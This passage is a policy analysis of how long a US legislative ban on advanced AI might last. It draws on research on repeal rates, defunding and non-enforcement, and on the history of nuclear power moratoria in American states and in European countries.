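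Some statutes let the president waive them. A 1995 law required the United States to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem but allowed the president to postpone the move for six months at a time for national security reasons. Presidents of both parties did so for nearly two decades. A similar waiver in an AI ban would let a president worried about China exempt military projects, or all American developers, without asking Congress.

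Congress can leave a ban in place but deny money to enforce it. Federal law still prohibits medical marijuana, but since 2014 Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state programmes that allow it. Opponents of a ban may find this easier than repeal, because most government agencies need new funding every year and funding bills are subject to the 60-vote rule. In early 2026, KIOS reports, Senate Democrats refused to advance money for immigration enforcement, and the Department of Homeland Security shut down from 14 February. Forty-one senators, too few to repeal a ban, could similarly threaten an AI regulator's budget by blocking its funding bill.

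Congress can also lock in a ban by defunding the work needed to lift or relax it. Federal law forbids people with serious criminal convictions to own guns but lets them apply to a federal agency for an exemption. In 1992 Congress stopped funding the agency's review of those applications. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that applicants could not turn to the courts instead, because the agency had never denied their applications. Congress could prolong the pause in the September bill in the same way, by barring the new department from spending money on the rules that would end the pause.

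A president can also decline to enforce a ban. In 2024 large majorities in Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, unless its owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, which took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times while he arranged a sale. The app stayed available to Americans for most of the time the law prohibited it.

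Companies take a risk if they rely on a president's promise not to enforce the ban. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so a developer who trained a banned system under a friendly president could be charged under the next one. For a company planning to spend billions of dollars on data centers and chips, such a promise is worth much less than repeal, though it might be enough for a company that believed it was a year away from superintelligence.

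Courts can end a ban without action by Congress. A 1992 federal law prevented most states from legalising sports betting until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018 because it told state legislatures what laws they could pass. A national AI ban would differ by applying to companies directly, but developers could argue that it restricts speech or that terms such as "most domains" are too vague to support criminal penalties. Judges could also uphold the ban but read it narrowly. Congress could respond by passing a clearer law, but it would again need 60 senators and a president willing to sign.

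## How often are laws repealed, and how long do they last?

Legislatures seldom repeal the laws they pass. Among American state policies that narrowly won a referendum, nearly four in five are still in place a century later. Major acts of Congress seem to be most at risk about ten years after they pass, when their opponents may be back in power. Studies of how long laws last measure different things: outright repeal, amendment, the end of a programme's funding, or whether a policy is still on the books.

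### From a repeal rate to a lifetime

The repeal rate is the chance that a legislature will repeal a law in a given year if the law is still in force. If the rate r is the same every year, the share of laws that survive for t years is

S(t) = (1 − r)^t

and half of them have gone after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r) years. At 2% a year that comes to about 34 years, and at 5% to about 13.5.

| Repeal rate per year | Half of laws gone after | Still in force after 10 years | Still in force after 50 years |
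|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 277 years | 98% | 88% |
| 1% | 69 years | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 34 years | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% | Under 1% |

Small differences in the annual repeal rate matter a lot. An AI ban would have an 18% chance of being repealed within ten years at a rate of 2%, and a 40% chance at 5%. The higher rate would worry someone who wanted the ban to last ten years, but the lower rate would be much more worrying to someone who feared that a mistaken ban would last fifty.

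Actual repeal rates are not constant, so the table is only a rough guide.

### Repeals of major federal laws

In 2010 the political scientist Jordan Ragusa published a study of repeals of landmark federal laws between 1951 and 2006. He used survival analysis to estimate, for each two-year Congress after a law passes, the chance of repeal among the laws still standing. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* reports that this chance rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, and then fell steadily. The post, written soon after Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, concluded that the act would be most at risk of repeal about a decade later, and less so in the next session.

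The most serious attempt came in 2017, seven years after the act passed. By then Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House, and had held more than fifty symbolic repeal votes over six years, according to the publisher's description of Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*, a 2020 book on repeals. They still failed to repeal most of the law, and a pared-down version lost in the Senate 49 to 51. A single law cannot confirm or refute Ragusa's curve, but this one shows that a law can survive a period of high risk.

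The risk of repeal rises at first, presumably because opponents need time to win enough elections. It may fall later because people get used to laws as they age, or because some laws were fragile from the start and Congress repealed those first. If half of all laws had an annual repeal rate of 6% and the other half a rate of 0.5%, the average would fall from 3.25% to about 1.3% after 30 years because most of the fragile laws would be gone, even though no individual law had become safer. Under either explanation, an AI ban that had survived for 15 years would be less likely to be repealed than a new one, but its age itself would protect it only under the first.

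Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later built a larger dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeals came in bursts. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that they were more common when the majority party was ideologically united and when it had just returned to power after a long time in the minority. An LSE summary (2015) gives the example of 1994, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years.

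In their statistical model, repeals were also more common once voters had removed the coalition that passed a law and the views of Congress as a whole had moved left or right. LegBranch adds that repeals were less likely when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically, which fits the earlier account of veto points. Partisan factors had the largest effects. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead note that a Congress that passes many laws does not automatically repeal many, and they describe repeals as long contests between two "teams".

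These findings are mixed on whether Republicans would repeal an AI ban passed by Democrats. The House changed hands in six elections from 1994 to 2026, so long spells in the minority have become rare. Republicans might therefore return to power without decades of accumulated grievances, which could make repeal less likely. But both parties are now far more united than they were for most of the period since 1877, which could make it more likely. Much would also depend on whether the ban became a partisan issue.

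One quick repeal happened without a change of party control. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which gave older Americans better protection against large medical bills. The House approved it by 328 votes to 72, and President Reagan signed it. The next year the House voted 360 to 66 to repeal it, with Democrats still in control of both chambers and a Republican still in the White House. Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement* notes that this case does not meet all of Ragusa's conditions for a successful repeal. Older people had to pay for the act themselves, including through a surtax on those with higher incomes, and many already had similar cover from a former employer. They complained loudly, and members of Congress who had voted for the act changed their minds. An AI ban could be repealed as quickly if its costs were obvious within months and fell on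 people who vote.

### Programmes that lose their funding

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied spending instead of repeal votes. They followed every federal domestic programme that began between 1971 and 2003 and recorded whether it continued, grew, shrank or ended. Changes in the partisan make-up of Congress strongly affected how long programmes lasted and how much money they received. A programme was at greater risk the more the sitting Congress differed from the one that created it.

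Estimates of how long government agencies last depend on which agencies are counted. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973, a loss of about a third of one percent a year. David Lewis, in a 2002 article, counted agencies created after 1946 and found that 62% no longer existed by 1997. Kaufman's method missed agencies that began and ended between his two dates, and many of the agencies in Lewis's data were young. The September bill relies on a new department, which is riskier than relying on an old one, though cabinet departments tend to last much longer than the small offices and boards that make up much of Lewis's count.

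### Amendments

Congress amends laws more readily than it repeals them. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied how long significant laws went without amendment and found that laws from diverse coalitions changed sooner than laws from strong, unified ones. They attribute this to a unified coalition's ability to write the law it wants and protect it against later changes.

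In a follow-up project, Maltzman and Shipan found that laws last longer if they pass when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, if the two chambers hold similar views, and if the laws are simpler and less divisive. Laws that were divisive, complex, or passed under divided government also reached the courts sooner. Severability clauses, which let a court strike down part of a law and keep the rest, made no difference to the timing, although some lawyers had suspected they would encourage early lawsuits.

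Any AI ban that becomes law before January 2029 will come from a divided government and will probably be complicated. On this evidence, Congress would amend it fairly soon and courts would hear early challenges to it. However, a ban passed over a veto would have to be less divisive than most laws, which would make it more likely to last.

Amendment and repeal can have different causes. Two parties that compromise on a law may both want to adjust its details, but if both voted for it, neither has much reason to repeal it. Amendments can also strengthen a law, so early amendment of a ban would not always be bad for its supporters.

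*The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation (Whyman 2016), has the largest dataset, tracing all 268,935 provisions of federal law passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable provisions had gone through long deliberation, usually in several committees of each chamber, and had come to a vote before the last moments of a session. They also tended to come from Congresses with experience in the policy area. A ban on advanced AI would be the first law of its kind, and if Congress passed it in a hurry after an accident, it would lack nearly all of these advantages. These findings are correlations, though, and Congress may deliberate longest over bills that already have broad support, which would probably have lasted anyway.

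### Measures that barely passed and barely failed

All these studies have trouble separating the effect of passing a law from the effect of the policy's popularity. A law may last for decades because of legal lock-in, meaning that repeal is difficult, or because most people still want it.

In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff assembled the histories of more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900. He used close referendums to separate the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its popularity. Comparing all the measures that passed with all those that failed would mix the two, since a policy that wins 70% of the vote is more popular than one that wins 30%, and we would expect to find it in force more often later even if the referendum had changed nothing.

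He therefore used only measures whose result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure with 50.4% of the vote has almost the same support as one with 49.6%, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed the two results. But the first became law and the second did not. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The effect of passing a measure, t years later, is

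effect(t) = share of narrow winners in place − share of narrow losers in place

The comparison works as long as campaigners cannot control the result precisely enough to make proposals that narrowly passed differ in some other way from those that narrowly failed. If enactment had no lasting effect, later voters and legislators would gradually correct the chance results of the first vote, and the gap between the two groups would close.

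After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in place, against just under 40% of those that had barely failed. The effect of passing was also above 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years. The gap was 100 points on the day of the vote and shrank by about 60 over the century. Roughly 20 of those points came from policies that had passed but were no longer in place, and 40 from policies that had failed but later became law.

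A steady repeal rate of about 0.25% a year would leave 78% of the winning policies in place after a century, which is why the table above includes that rate. Freitas-Groff gives a half-life of about 50 years for the effect of passing a policy. That effect fades faster than the laws disappear because many of the defeated policies are eventually adopted. He suggests that new technology may often make a policy irrelevant before it is repealed.

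This is probably the best available measurement of legal lock-in. It suggests that about four in ten of these policies were in place a century later only because they had won a vote that could easily have gone the other way. About 60% of the narrow losers were not in place a century later, so failure can last too. A mistaken ban could be hard to undo, but if a ban narrowly fails, the country might also go without one for a very long time. Defeated campaigners can try again, however. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found no systematic pattern in how towns changed their approach after first losing a local vote on preserving land, but voters seemed to respond well when towns did revise it.

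Freitas-Groff also found a similar pattern in much smaller samples of congressional bills and foreign referendums. One difference is that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and something similar happened with taxes. When a policy can be set at many different levels, the losing side tends to get part of what it wanted eventually, so the original vote matters less. Congress could compromise on a pause with a compute threshold by setting the threshold higher, while a permanent ban on superintelligence leaves less to bargain over.

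The design is most informative about close votes. For measures with more than 55% support, the effect after a century is about 25% smaller in his simulations, mainly because popular policies tend to pass eventually anyway.

### Why laws last

Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mostly because people stop paying attention to them. A referendum takes place when interest in a subject is unusually high. Afterwards interest returns to normal, and nobody wants to spend time and money reopening the question. New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the law only in 2024, although prosecutors had hardly used it for decades.

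By this account an AI ban should be less secure than a typical state law. Persistence was lower for measures that directly affected more people, received more news coverage before the vote, or were likely to attract more interest later. AI companies would have billions of dollars at stake, and journalists would report each new foreign model as evidence for or against the ban. But he describes the effect of later interest as not hugely dramatic, and his ratings of a policy's importance did not predict how long its effects lasted, so a prominent ban would not necessarily be short-lived.

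Political scientists more often explain durable laws by policy feedback, in which a law changes politics in ways that help keep it in force. Paul Pierson set out the idea in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A law can create its own defenders, as Social Security did, and the money or legal rights it gives them often help them organise. People also make long-term plans around the law, such as how much to save for retirement, and repeal would upset those plans. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Pierson argued that this helps explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped. Each cut hurt an identifiable group badly, while the savings were spread thinly over all taxpayers.

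The Affordable Care Act fits this pattern. According to Scheffler (2024), it survived more than 70 repeal attempts in Congress and more than 2,000 legal challenges in its first decade, and now seems to have enough public support to continue. Millions of people had gained insurance through it by 2017, and many of them told their representatives so.

Feedback does not protect every law, as the 1989 Medicare repeal showed. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that lasted with others that did not. Congress's 1978 deregulation of airlines lasted because it transformed the industry. New airlines grew up under the new rules, and some companies that had done well under the old ones went bankrupt. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left the lobbyists and congressional committees as they were, and Congress added new breaks over the following years. In *Repeal-Proofing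 the Biden Administration*, a later review of *Congress in Reverse*, Patashnik urged Democrats to plan how their laws would survive as well as how they would pass.

Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies create their own support over time. This may be because the classic research on feedback deals with large benefit programmes, while the referendums he studied cover many subjects and often give nobody a regular payment. A ban on advanced AI resembles those measures more than it resembles Social Security, because its main benefit would be preventing a disaster rather than paying people regularly. Patashnik's airline example suggests that a ban could instead last by changing the industry so much that few companies remain that want the old rules back.

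### Laws that end without repeal

Repeal rates understate how often laws stop working. In December 2017, a few months after failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Republicans reduced the penalty for not having health insurance to zero but left the requirement in the statute. A count of repealed laws would miss this change, as well as the months in which the Justice Department did not enforce the TikTok ban. If Congress repealed 2% of AI bans a year and presidents stopped enforcing another 3%, half of the bans would stop working within about 13.5 years, compared with 34 years if repeal were the only cause.

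Few of the laws in these studies are bans on a technology. Freitas-Groff notes that he has too few observations on any single kind of policy to say whether it differs from the rest. This is a serious gap, because the reasons for banning a technology can change faster than the reasons for a pension or a tax.

When he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete, the effect of passing a measure grew, because legislatures often remove obsolete policies. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a ban would be lifted too late. But it is easy to repeal a law that everyone agrees is pointless. If experts disagreed about whether superintelligence had become safe to build, Congress would be deciding a disputed question, and the ban's supporters would still have their votes in the Senate.

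## What became of legal bans on nuclear power?

Since the 1970s, sixteen American states and several other countries have passed laws against building nuclear power plants, and some of the countries also ordered existing plants to close. Nuclear power is the best available comparison for a ban on AI because many legislatures banned the same technology and only some later lifted the ban. Most of the bans lasted for decades. Six of the sixteen states, Belgium and Sweden have lifted theirs completely, but none of them has opened a new power reactor since.

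### California's waste condition

California banned new nuclear plants in 1976. Lawmakers wrote the ban as a temporary measure, but it is still in force. The United States had no permanent place to put spent reactor fuel, which is highly radioactive. According to an analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2026), California can allow new plants only after the federal government approves a technology for reprocessing spent fuel (extracting the material that reactors can use again) and there is a demonstrated way to dispose of the most dangerous waste. The California Energy Commission, a state agency, must confirm both. The state's legal code still declares a policy of encouraging nuclear energy "wherever feasible".

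Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that owns the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but states may judge whether a power plant makes economic sense. The Court accepted that a plant's costs could become unpredictable if there was nowhere to put its waste.

In 1976 the wait looked short because federal officials expected to open a waste repository by about 1985. A 1982 law then required the government to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the site, but Nevada fought the choice and Congress withdrew funding in 2011, according to *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*, an overview by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for missing the 1998 deadline,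 but there is still no site.

California therefore tied its ban to a decision it does not control. Neither the state's voters nor the companies that want to build reactors can open a federal repository, and the federal officials who could do so have no particular reason to hurry for California's sake. Finland has built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but that doesn't count because the approval has to come from the US government. In the 50 years since the temporary ban began, neither the Energy Commission nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, has found that a disposal technology exists.

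Opponents of nuclear power think California's ban still serves its purpose. Haakon Williams of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, says in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* that the country is "no closer to a responsible solution" for spent fuel. If he is right, the reason for the ban still holds. But California's lawmakers no longer treat that reason as decisive. They extended the life of Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, from 2025 to 2030, although it will produce more spent fuel. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that they now worry much less about storing spent fuel than about reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. Critics reply that solar, wind and batteries are cheaper than new reactors and faster to build.

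The ban also made it harder to find out whether the state should lift it. According to Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, state agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 models of a carbon-free grid because new plants were illegal. Calderon's 2026 bill, AB 2647, would originally have exempted any reactor whose design the NRC had licensed (Davis Vanguard, 2026). Environmental groups objected, and in April the bill was amended to order a study instead. That was still an advance, since a 2024 bill for a study of small reactors had died in committee (California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2647 in September, so agencies may now evaluate nuclear power, but the ban on new plants remains.

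### The states that lifted their bans

The U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024) counts sixteen states that have had some form of ban. Some prohibited new plants outright, others required approval from the legislature or the voters, and many barred new plants until a waste site was available. Wisconsin was the first to repeal its ban, in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022.

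Illinois lifted its 1987 ban in two steps. Governor JB Pritzker vetoed a bill to lift it in August 2023, then later that year signed one that allowed only reactors of up to 300 megawatts, about a third of the size of a typical American reactor. That law had little immediate effect because, although companies were marketing reactors that small in the United States, none of their new designs was running there yet. A second law, signed on 8 January 2026, removed the size limit.

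New Jersey lifted its ban in April 2026. A state coastal law had required any new plant to have a method of waste disposal approved by the NRC, a standard no developer could meet, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). The new law lets a state official approve a plant if its waste storage is safe and complies with NRC rules. Developers can arrange such storage without waiting for Congress.

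Wisconsin, Kentucky, West Virginia, Illinois and New Jersey had tied their bans to waste disposal and later lifted them, though none of them had met the original condition. They lacked a waste repository, as California did, and their legislatures eventually removed or rewrote the condition. It therefore took a vote to end these bans, just as it would have for an unconditional ban.

No state fully repealed its ban before 2016, by which time the bans had been in force for a combined total of more than 500 years. Since then, six have been repealed over roughly 140 more combined years, a rate of about 4% a year. The average over the whole period is just under 1% a year, which is far too high for the first four decades and far too low for the last one. Major federal laws seem to be most at risk about ten years after they pass, but all six bans were at least 25 years old when they ended.

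The nuclear industry had already tried to overturn bans in six states, including Kentucky, in 2009 and failed in all of them, according to an anti-nuclear group's count in Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*. Two things had changed by the time repeal succeeded.

One change that preceded the repeals was in party control of state governments. In Kentucky, Republicans won the state House in November 2016 for the first time in nearly a century, and the repeal passed a few months later. Montana's repeal came in the first year since 2004 that Republicans held both the legislature and the governorship. West Virginia's came after Republicans won the legislature in 2014, ending more than 80 years in the minority. Ragusa and Birkhead found a similar pattern in Congress, where repeals were more common after a party returned from a long spell out of power.

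The other was demand for electricity. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Bans Tumble as Once-Skeptical States Seek Carbon Cuts* (2021) described states that wanted to cut carbon emissions and save jobs in towns losing their coal plants. By 2026, officials were more worried about running short of power. A month before the Illinois law, state regulators projected shortfalls within three to five years, according to Shaw Local's *State Sen. Rezin reacts to passage of energy reform bill* (2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute attributes much of the new demand to AI, along with manufacturing and electrification.

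Illinois repealed its ban as part of a large energy package. State Senator Sue Rezin, a Republican and one of the ban's longest-standing opponents, criticised the package because it also subsidised batteries and gave regulators more power over rates. Bundling won votes for the repeal from people who cared more about batteries, but it lost Rezin's support.

Eight states still have bans: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Connecticut and New York have restrictions that cover only some places. Oregon allows a new plant only if there is a federal waste site and voters statewide approve it. In Massachusetts, where voters approved the ban in 1982, Governor Maura Healey's administration is backing repeal bills, NEPM's *Power moves and penny pinches* (2026) reported on 30 November. But while New Jersey was repealing its ban, the chair of the New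 York Senate's energy committee was planning to propose a new two-year moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

### Phase-outs and reversals in Europe

The American bans apply only to new plants. Several European countries passed phase-outs, which also set a time for existing reactors to close.

**Belgium** passed a law in 2003, under a coalition that included the Green parties, that banned new nuclear plants and required each of the country's seven reactors to close after 40 years. Parliament postponed several of the closures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared, the government agreed to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035. In May 2025, under a new government without the Greens, parliament repealed the law by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. Two more reactors still closed later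 that year. Their owner, the French company Engie, had spent years preparing to shut them and did not want to keep them running.

**Sweden** held a referendum in 1980 in which all three options involved phasing out nuclear power, and parliament then set 2010 as the final year. A 1987 law banned new reactors and even prohibited drawing up designs or calculating costs for one. Critics called this last provision the "thought ban", and parliament removed it in 2006. Two reactors closed early, in 1999 and 2005, but ten were still running in 2010, when parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. In 2023, parliament dropped its limits on the number and location of reactors. No replacement has opened. Four of the ten reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because electricity prices were low and a special tax on nuclear plants was high.

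In 2002, Germany banned new nuclear plants and limited how much more electricity each existing reactor could produce, which gave reactors a lifetime of about 32 years. In 2010 a centre-right government extended those lifetimes by an average of 12 years but kept the ban on new plants. The extension lasted less than a year. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, the German parliament voted 513 to 79 for fixed closing dates, which were law by August. The last three reactors shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas shortage. The government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation, partly for investments they had made expecting the 2010 extension to last.

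**Italy.** Italian voters can strike provisions out of existing laws by referendum. In November 1987, a year and a half after the Chernobyl disaster, they removed several that had helped the government build nuclear plants. The referendum did not propose a ban on nuclear power, but politicians treated the result as a vote against it, and the last plants closed in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law in 2009 to revive nuclear power. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster, about 94% of those voting rejected the plan. In October 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill that would authorise the government to write a new legal framework for nuclear power, and sent it to parliament.

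Switzerland has had both a temporary ban on new nuclear plants and one with no end date. In 1990 voters approved a ten-year moratorium. It expired in 2000, and voters rejected an extension in 2003. Electricity companies applied to build new plants in 2008, but the government suspended the applications within days of the Fukushima accident. In 2017, 58% of voters backed a law that bans new plants indefinitely but lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe. The law took effect in 2018.

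The Swiss government announced in 2024 that it wanted to lift this ban. According to Fortune (2024), it considered the ban "not compatible" with the goal of carbon neutrality by 2050. The upper house of parliament agreed by 26 votes to 12, as Bousfield reports in *Switzerland inches closer to reversing nuclear power plant ban*. World Radio Switzerland reports that in June 2026 the lower house first sent the proposal back by 100 votes to 97, because members wanted to know who would pay for a new plant, and then approved it by 108 to 87.

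The ban survives for now because Swiss citizens can force a vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures. Opponents of lifting the ban say they have collected more than 131,800, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss referendum against new nuclear power stations submitted in Bern*. They argue that voters chose renewable energy three times, in 2017, 2023 and 2024. The vote will take place on 28 February 2027. Because the ban is in an ordinary statute, not the constitution, those who want to lift it need a majority of voters but not of cantons.

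### A ban without an industry

Australia has never had a nuclear power plant. In 1998 the government wanted a new radiation safety law, partly so that it could replace an old research reactor near Sydney. It accepted a ban on nuclear power plants to get the law through the Senate, and legislators hardly debated the ban. A 1999 environmental law also prohibits the plants. Both bans are still in force, and New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland have their own, so repealing the federal bans would not be enough to allow plants in those states.

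The conservative opposition promised to lift the federal bans and build reactors at seven sites, then lost the 2025 election heavily. Many other issues influenced that result, but it gave politicians little reason to try again soon. A provision that took almost no political effort to pass in 1998 had become a major election issue by the time anyone seriously tried to remove it.

### What was built after repeal

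Repeal changes the law at once, but a legislature that wants the technology back also has to reverse the ban's effects. None of the places that have fully lifted their bans has built a new reactor so far, including Wisconsin, which repealed its ban ten years ago. In Kentucky, "a years-long lapse" followed the 2017 repeal before legislators returned to nuclear power in 2022, according to GAIN (2025), a federal programme that supports nuclear companies. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* reported that Kentucky created a programme in April 2026 to help developers apply for permits, and that the state still had no nuclear capacity.

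Illinois and New Jersey have moved faster. Governor Pritzker of Illinois has ordered the development of at least two gigawatts of new nuclear capacity, with construction expected to begin by 2033, and nine communities have expressed interest in hosting plants. A New Jersey law of July 2026 starts a process to buy at least 1,100 megawatts, about the output of one large reactor. The bill passed both houses unanimously, according to WBJB's *Governor Sherrill Signs Legislation Launching Procurement Process for New Nuclear Energy* (2026). Customers will pay nothing until a plant is supplying power and will not cover cost overruns, which may make it harder to find a builder.

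The bans do not explain all of this delay, because states without bans also built very little. For most of the time the bans were in force, hardly anyone wanted to build a reactor, and no American utility ordered one between 1979 and the late 2000s. The Department of Energy describes the two units completed at Plant Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 as the first new reactors built in the United States in more than 30 years. Georgia had no ban, yet the project finished seven years late and cost more than twice its original budget.

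The bans probably lasted partly because utilities with no plans for a reactor had no reason to spend money lobbying for the right to build one. When electricity became scarce and technology companies started looking for new sources of power, some companies had a reason to oppose the bans, and repeals became more common.

Reactors also take so long to plan and build that a ban keeps having an effect well after it ends. Its practical life is roughly

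practical life = years until repeal + years from repeal to the first new plant

If Swiss voters lift their ban in 2027, it will have been law for nine years. Albert Rösti, the energy minister, has said that the country must start now to be ready in about 15 years, so the ban's practical effect would last around 24 years. That assumes somebody wants to build a new plant, and there are no concrete plans for one, according to a German news agency report carried by Fakti.

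Investors also have to believe that a repeal will last. A new reactor may take ten years to build and several decades to pay for itself, so a company needs to trust that the law will hold for much longer than one government's term. German utilities made plans around the 2010 extension and lost it within months. After Swiss voters refused to extend the moratorium, companies applied to build reactors, but then faced a new ban after Fukushima. When a repeal passes narrowly, as Sweden's did in 2010, investors know that the next parliament might reverse it.

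### Workers and suppliers

Germany lost skills as well as reactors, though the loss of skills is harder to measure. After the German decision in 2011, Siemens, the engineering company that had built all of the country's nuclear plants then in operation, announced that it was leaving the nuclear business. Specialists at the closed plants retired, moved to other work or stayed on to dismantle the reactors. Demolition crews brought down the cooling towers at Gundremmingen in Bavaria in October 2025. If Germany repealed its ban, it would still have to find a foreign designer and train new operators.

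Italy kept some of its nuclear expertise after closing its reactors because its companies worked abroad. Ansaldo Nucleare helped build reactors in Romania, and the utility Enel bought a controlling stake in Slovakia's nuclear operator. A ban in one country does much less damage to skills when other countries are still building reactors. Sweden kept several reactors running throughout its ban, so it still needed engineers, even though the "thought ban" prevented them from designing a new reactor for use at home.

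Skills can also disappear without a ban. By the time work began at Vogtle, few American firms had recent experience building reactors, and Westinghouse, which designed the plant, went bankrupt in 2017 partly because of its losses there. New Jersey has set up a task force that covers suppliers and worker training, both of which the state will have to rebuild after decades without construction. A state ban may have contributed little to this loss of skills, since the shortage is national.

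Closure is easier to reverse if the owner maintains the equipment. The Palisades plant in Michigan shut in 2022 for commercial reasons, and a new owner bought it to dismantle it. Little of that work had been done when public money became available for a restart, and in 2025 federal regulators allowed the plant to return to operating status. A phase-out that required owners to keep plants in working order for some years would cost more, but would make it easier for a later government to reopen them.

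### What separates the reversed bans from the rest

The table gives the position in late 2026. The years in force are approximate.

| Place | Legal form | Years in force | What prompted repeal or an attempt | New power reactors opened since repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 1983 law, waste and cost conditions | 33, repealed 2016 | Republican state government, interest in low-carbon power | None |
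| Kentucky | 1984 law, waste condition | 33, repealed 2017 | Change of party control, decline of coal | None |
| Montana | 1978 voter-approved law, statewide vote required | 42, repealed 2021 | Change of party control, closing coal plants | None |
| West Virginia | 1996 law, waste and cost conditions | 26, repealed 2022 | Change of party control, decline of coal | None |
| Illinois | 1987 law, waste condition | 36 for small reactors, 38 for large ones | Forecast power shortages | None, construction planned by 2033 |
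| New Jersey | Coastal law with a waste condition | About 50, lifted 2026 | High bills and rising demand | None, procurement under way |
| California | 1976 law, waste and reprocessing conditions | 50, still in force | Climate goals have led to a study | Not repealed |
| Massachusetts | 1982 voter-approved law, several conditions including a statewide vote | 44, still in force | High bills, repeal bills pending | Not repealed |
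| Belgium | 2003 phase-out law | 22, repealed 2025 | Gas crisis, government without Greens | None, two old reactors closed after repeal |
| Sweden | 1987 ban on new reactors, after a 1980 referendum | 23, relaxed 2010 and widened 2023 | Centre-right governments, climate goals | None, four old reactors closed |
| Germany | 2002 phase-out law | 24, still in force | Lifetimes extended in 2010, extension cancelled in 2011 | Ban on new plants never lifted |
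| Italy | Referendums that removed enabling laws | No plants since 1990 | 2009 restart, rejected in 2011; new bill in 2025 | None |
| Switzerland | 2017 law banning new plants | 8, still in force | Energy security, vote due February 2027 | Not repealed |
| Australia | 1998 and 1999 laws | 28 and 27, still in force | Opposition policy, defeated in 2025 | Not repealed |

The wording of the bans does little to explain which states repealed them. Kentucky and California both barred new plants until there was a federal waste site; Kentucky has since lifted that condition, while California has kept it. Voters approved the restrictions in both Montana and Massachusetts, but only Montana's legislature has repealed them.

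Party control explains more. Each of the six American repeals passed when one party held both chambers of the legislature and the governor's office, and Belgium and Sweden acted under governments that did not depend on green parties. Unified control is not enough, since Democrats have run California for years without lifting its ban. Repeal depends on whether many people in the governing party still care about the original reasons for the ban. In California and Massachusetts many do, though fewer than before.

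Existing plants also seem to make repeal more likely. Nuclear power supplies more than half of the electricity generated in Illinois and about 42% of New Jersey's, so both states have workers, local officials and companies with an interest in building more. Of the eight states that still have bans, only California and Minnesota have a working nuclear plant. Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their bans without having any plants, but they had coal towns looking for a replacement for coal. A phase-out can therefore be harder to repeal than a ban on new plants, because once the last reactor has closed, the people who would have campaigned for repeal have moved on to other jobs.

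Accidents have repeatedly turned policy against nuclear power. Chernobyl preceded Italy's first referendum, and within a few months Fukushima ended Italy's restart, Germany's extension of reactor lifetimes and Switzerland's applications for new reactors. The Fukushima accident did not happen in any of these three countries, and the safety of their own reactors barely changed between February and April 2011.

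## What became of bans and moratoria on other technologies and goods?

Bans on other technologies and goods have often outlasted their original end dates. Switzerland's five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops now runs until 2030, 25 years after it began, and Congress has renewed a one-year ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos every year since 1996. The bans on alcohol, offshore drilling and crude oil exports ended when a large industry or many voters expected to gain from lifting them, which seems to have mattered more than whether the law had an end date.

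### Halts in biological research

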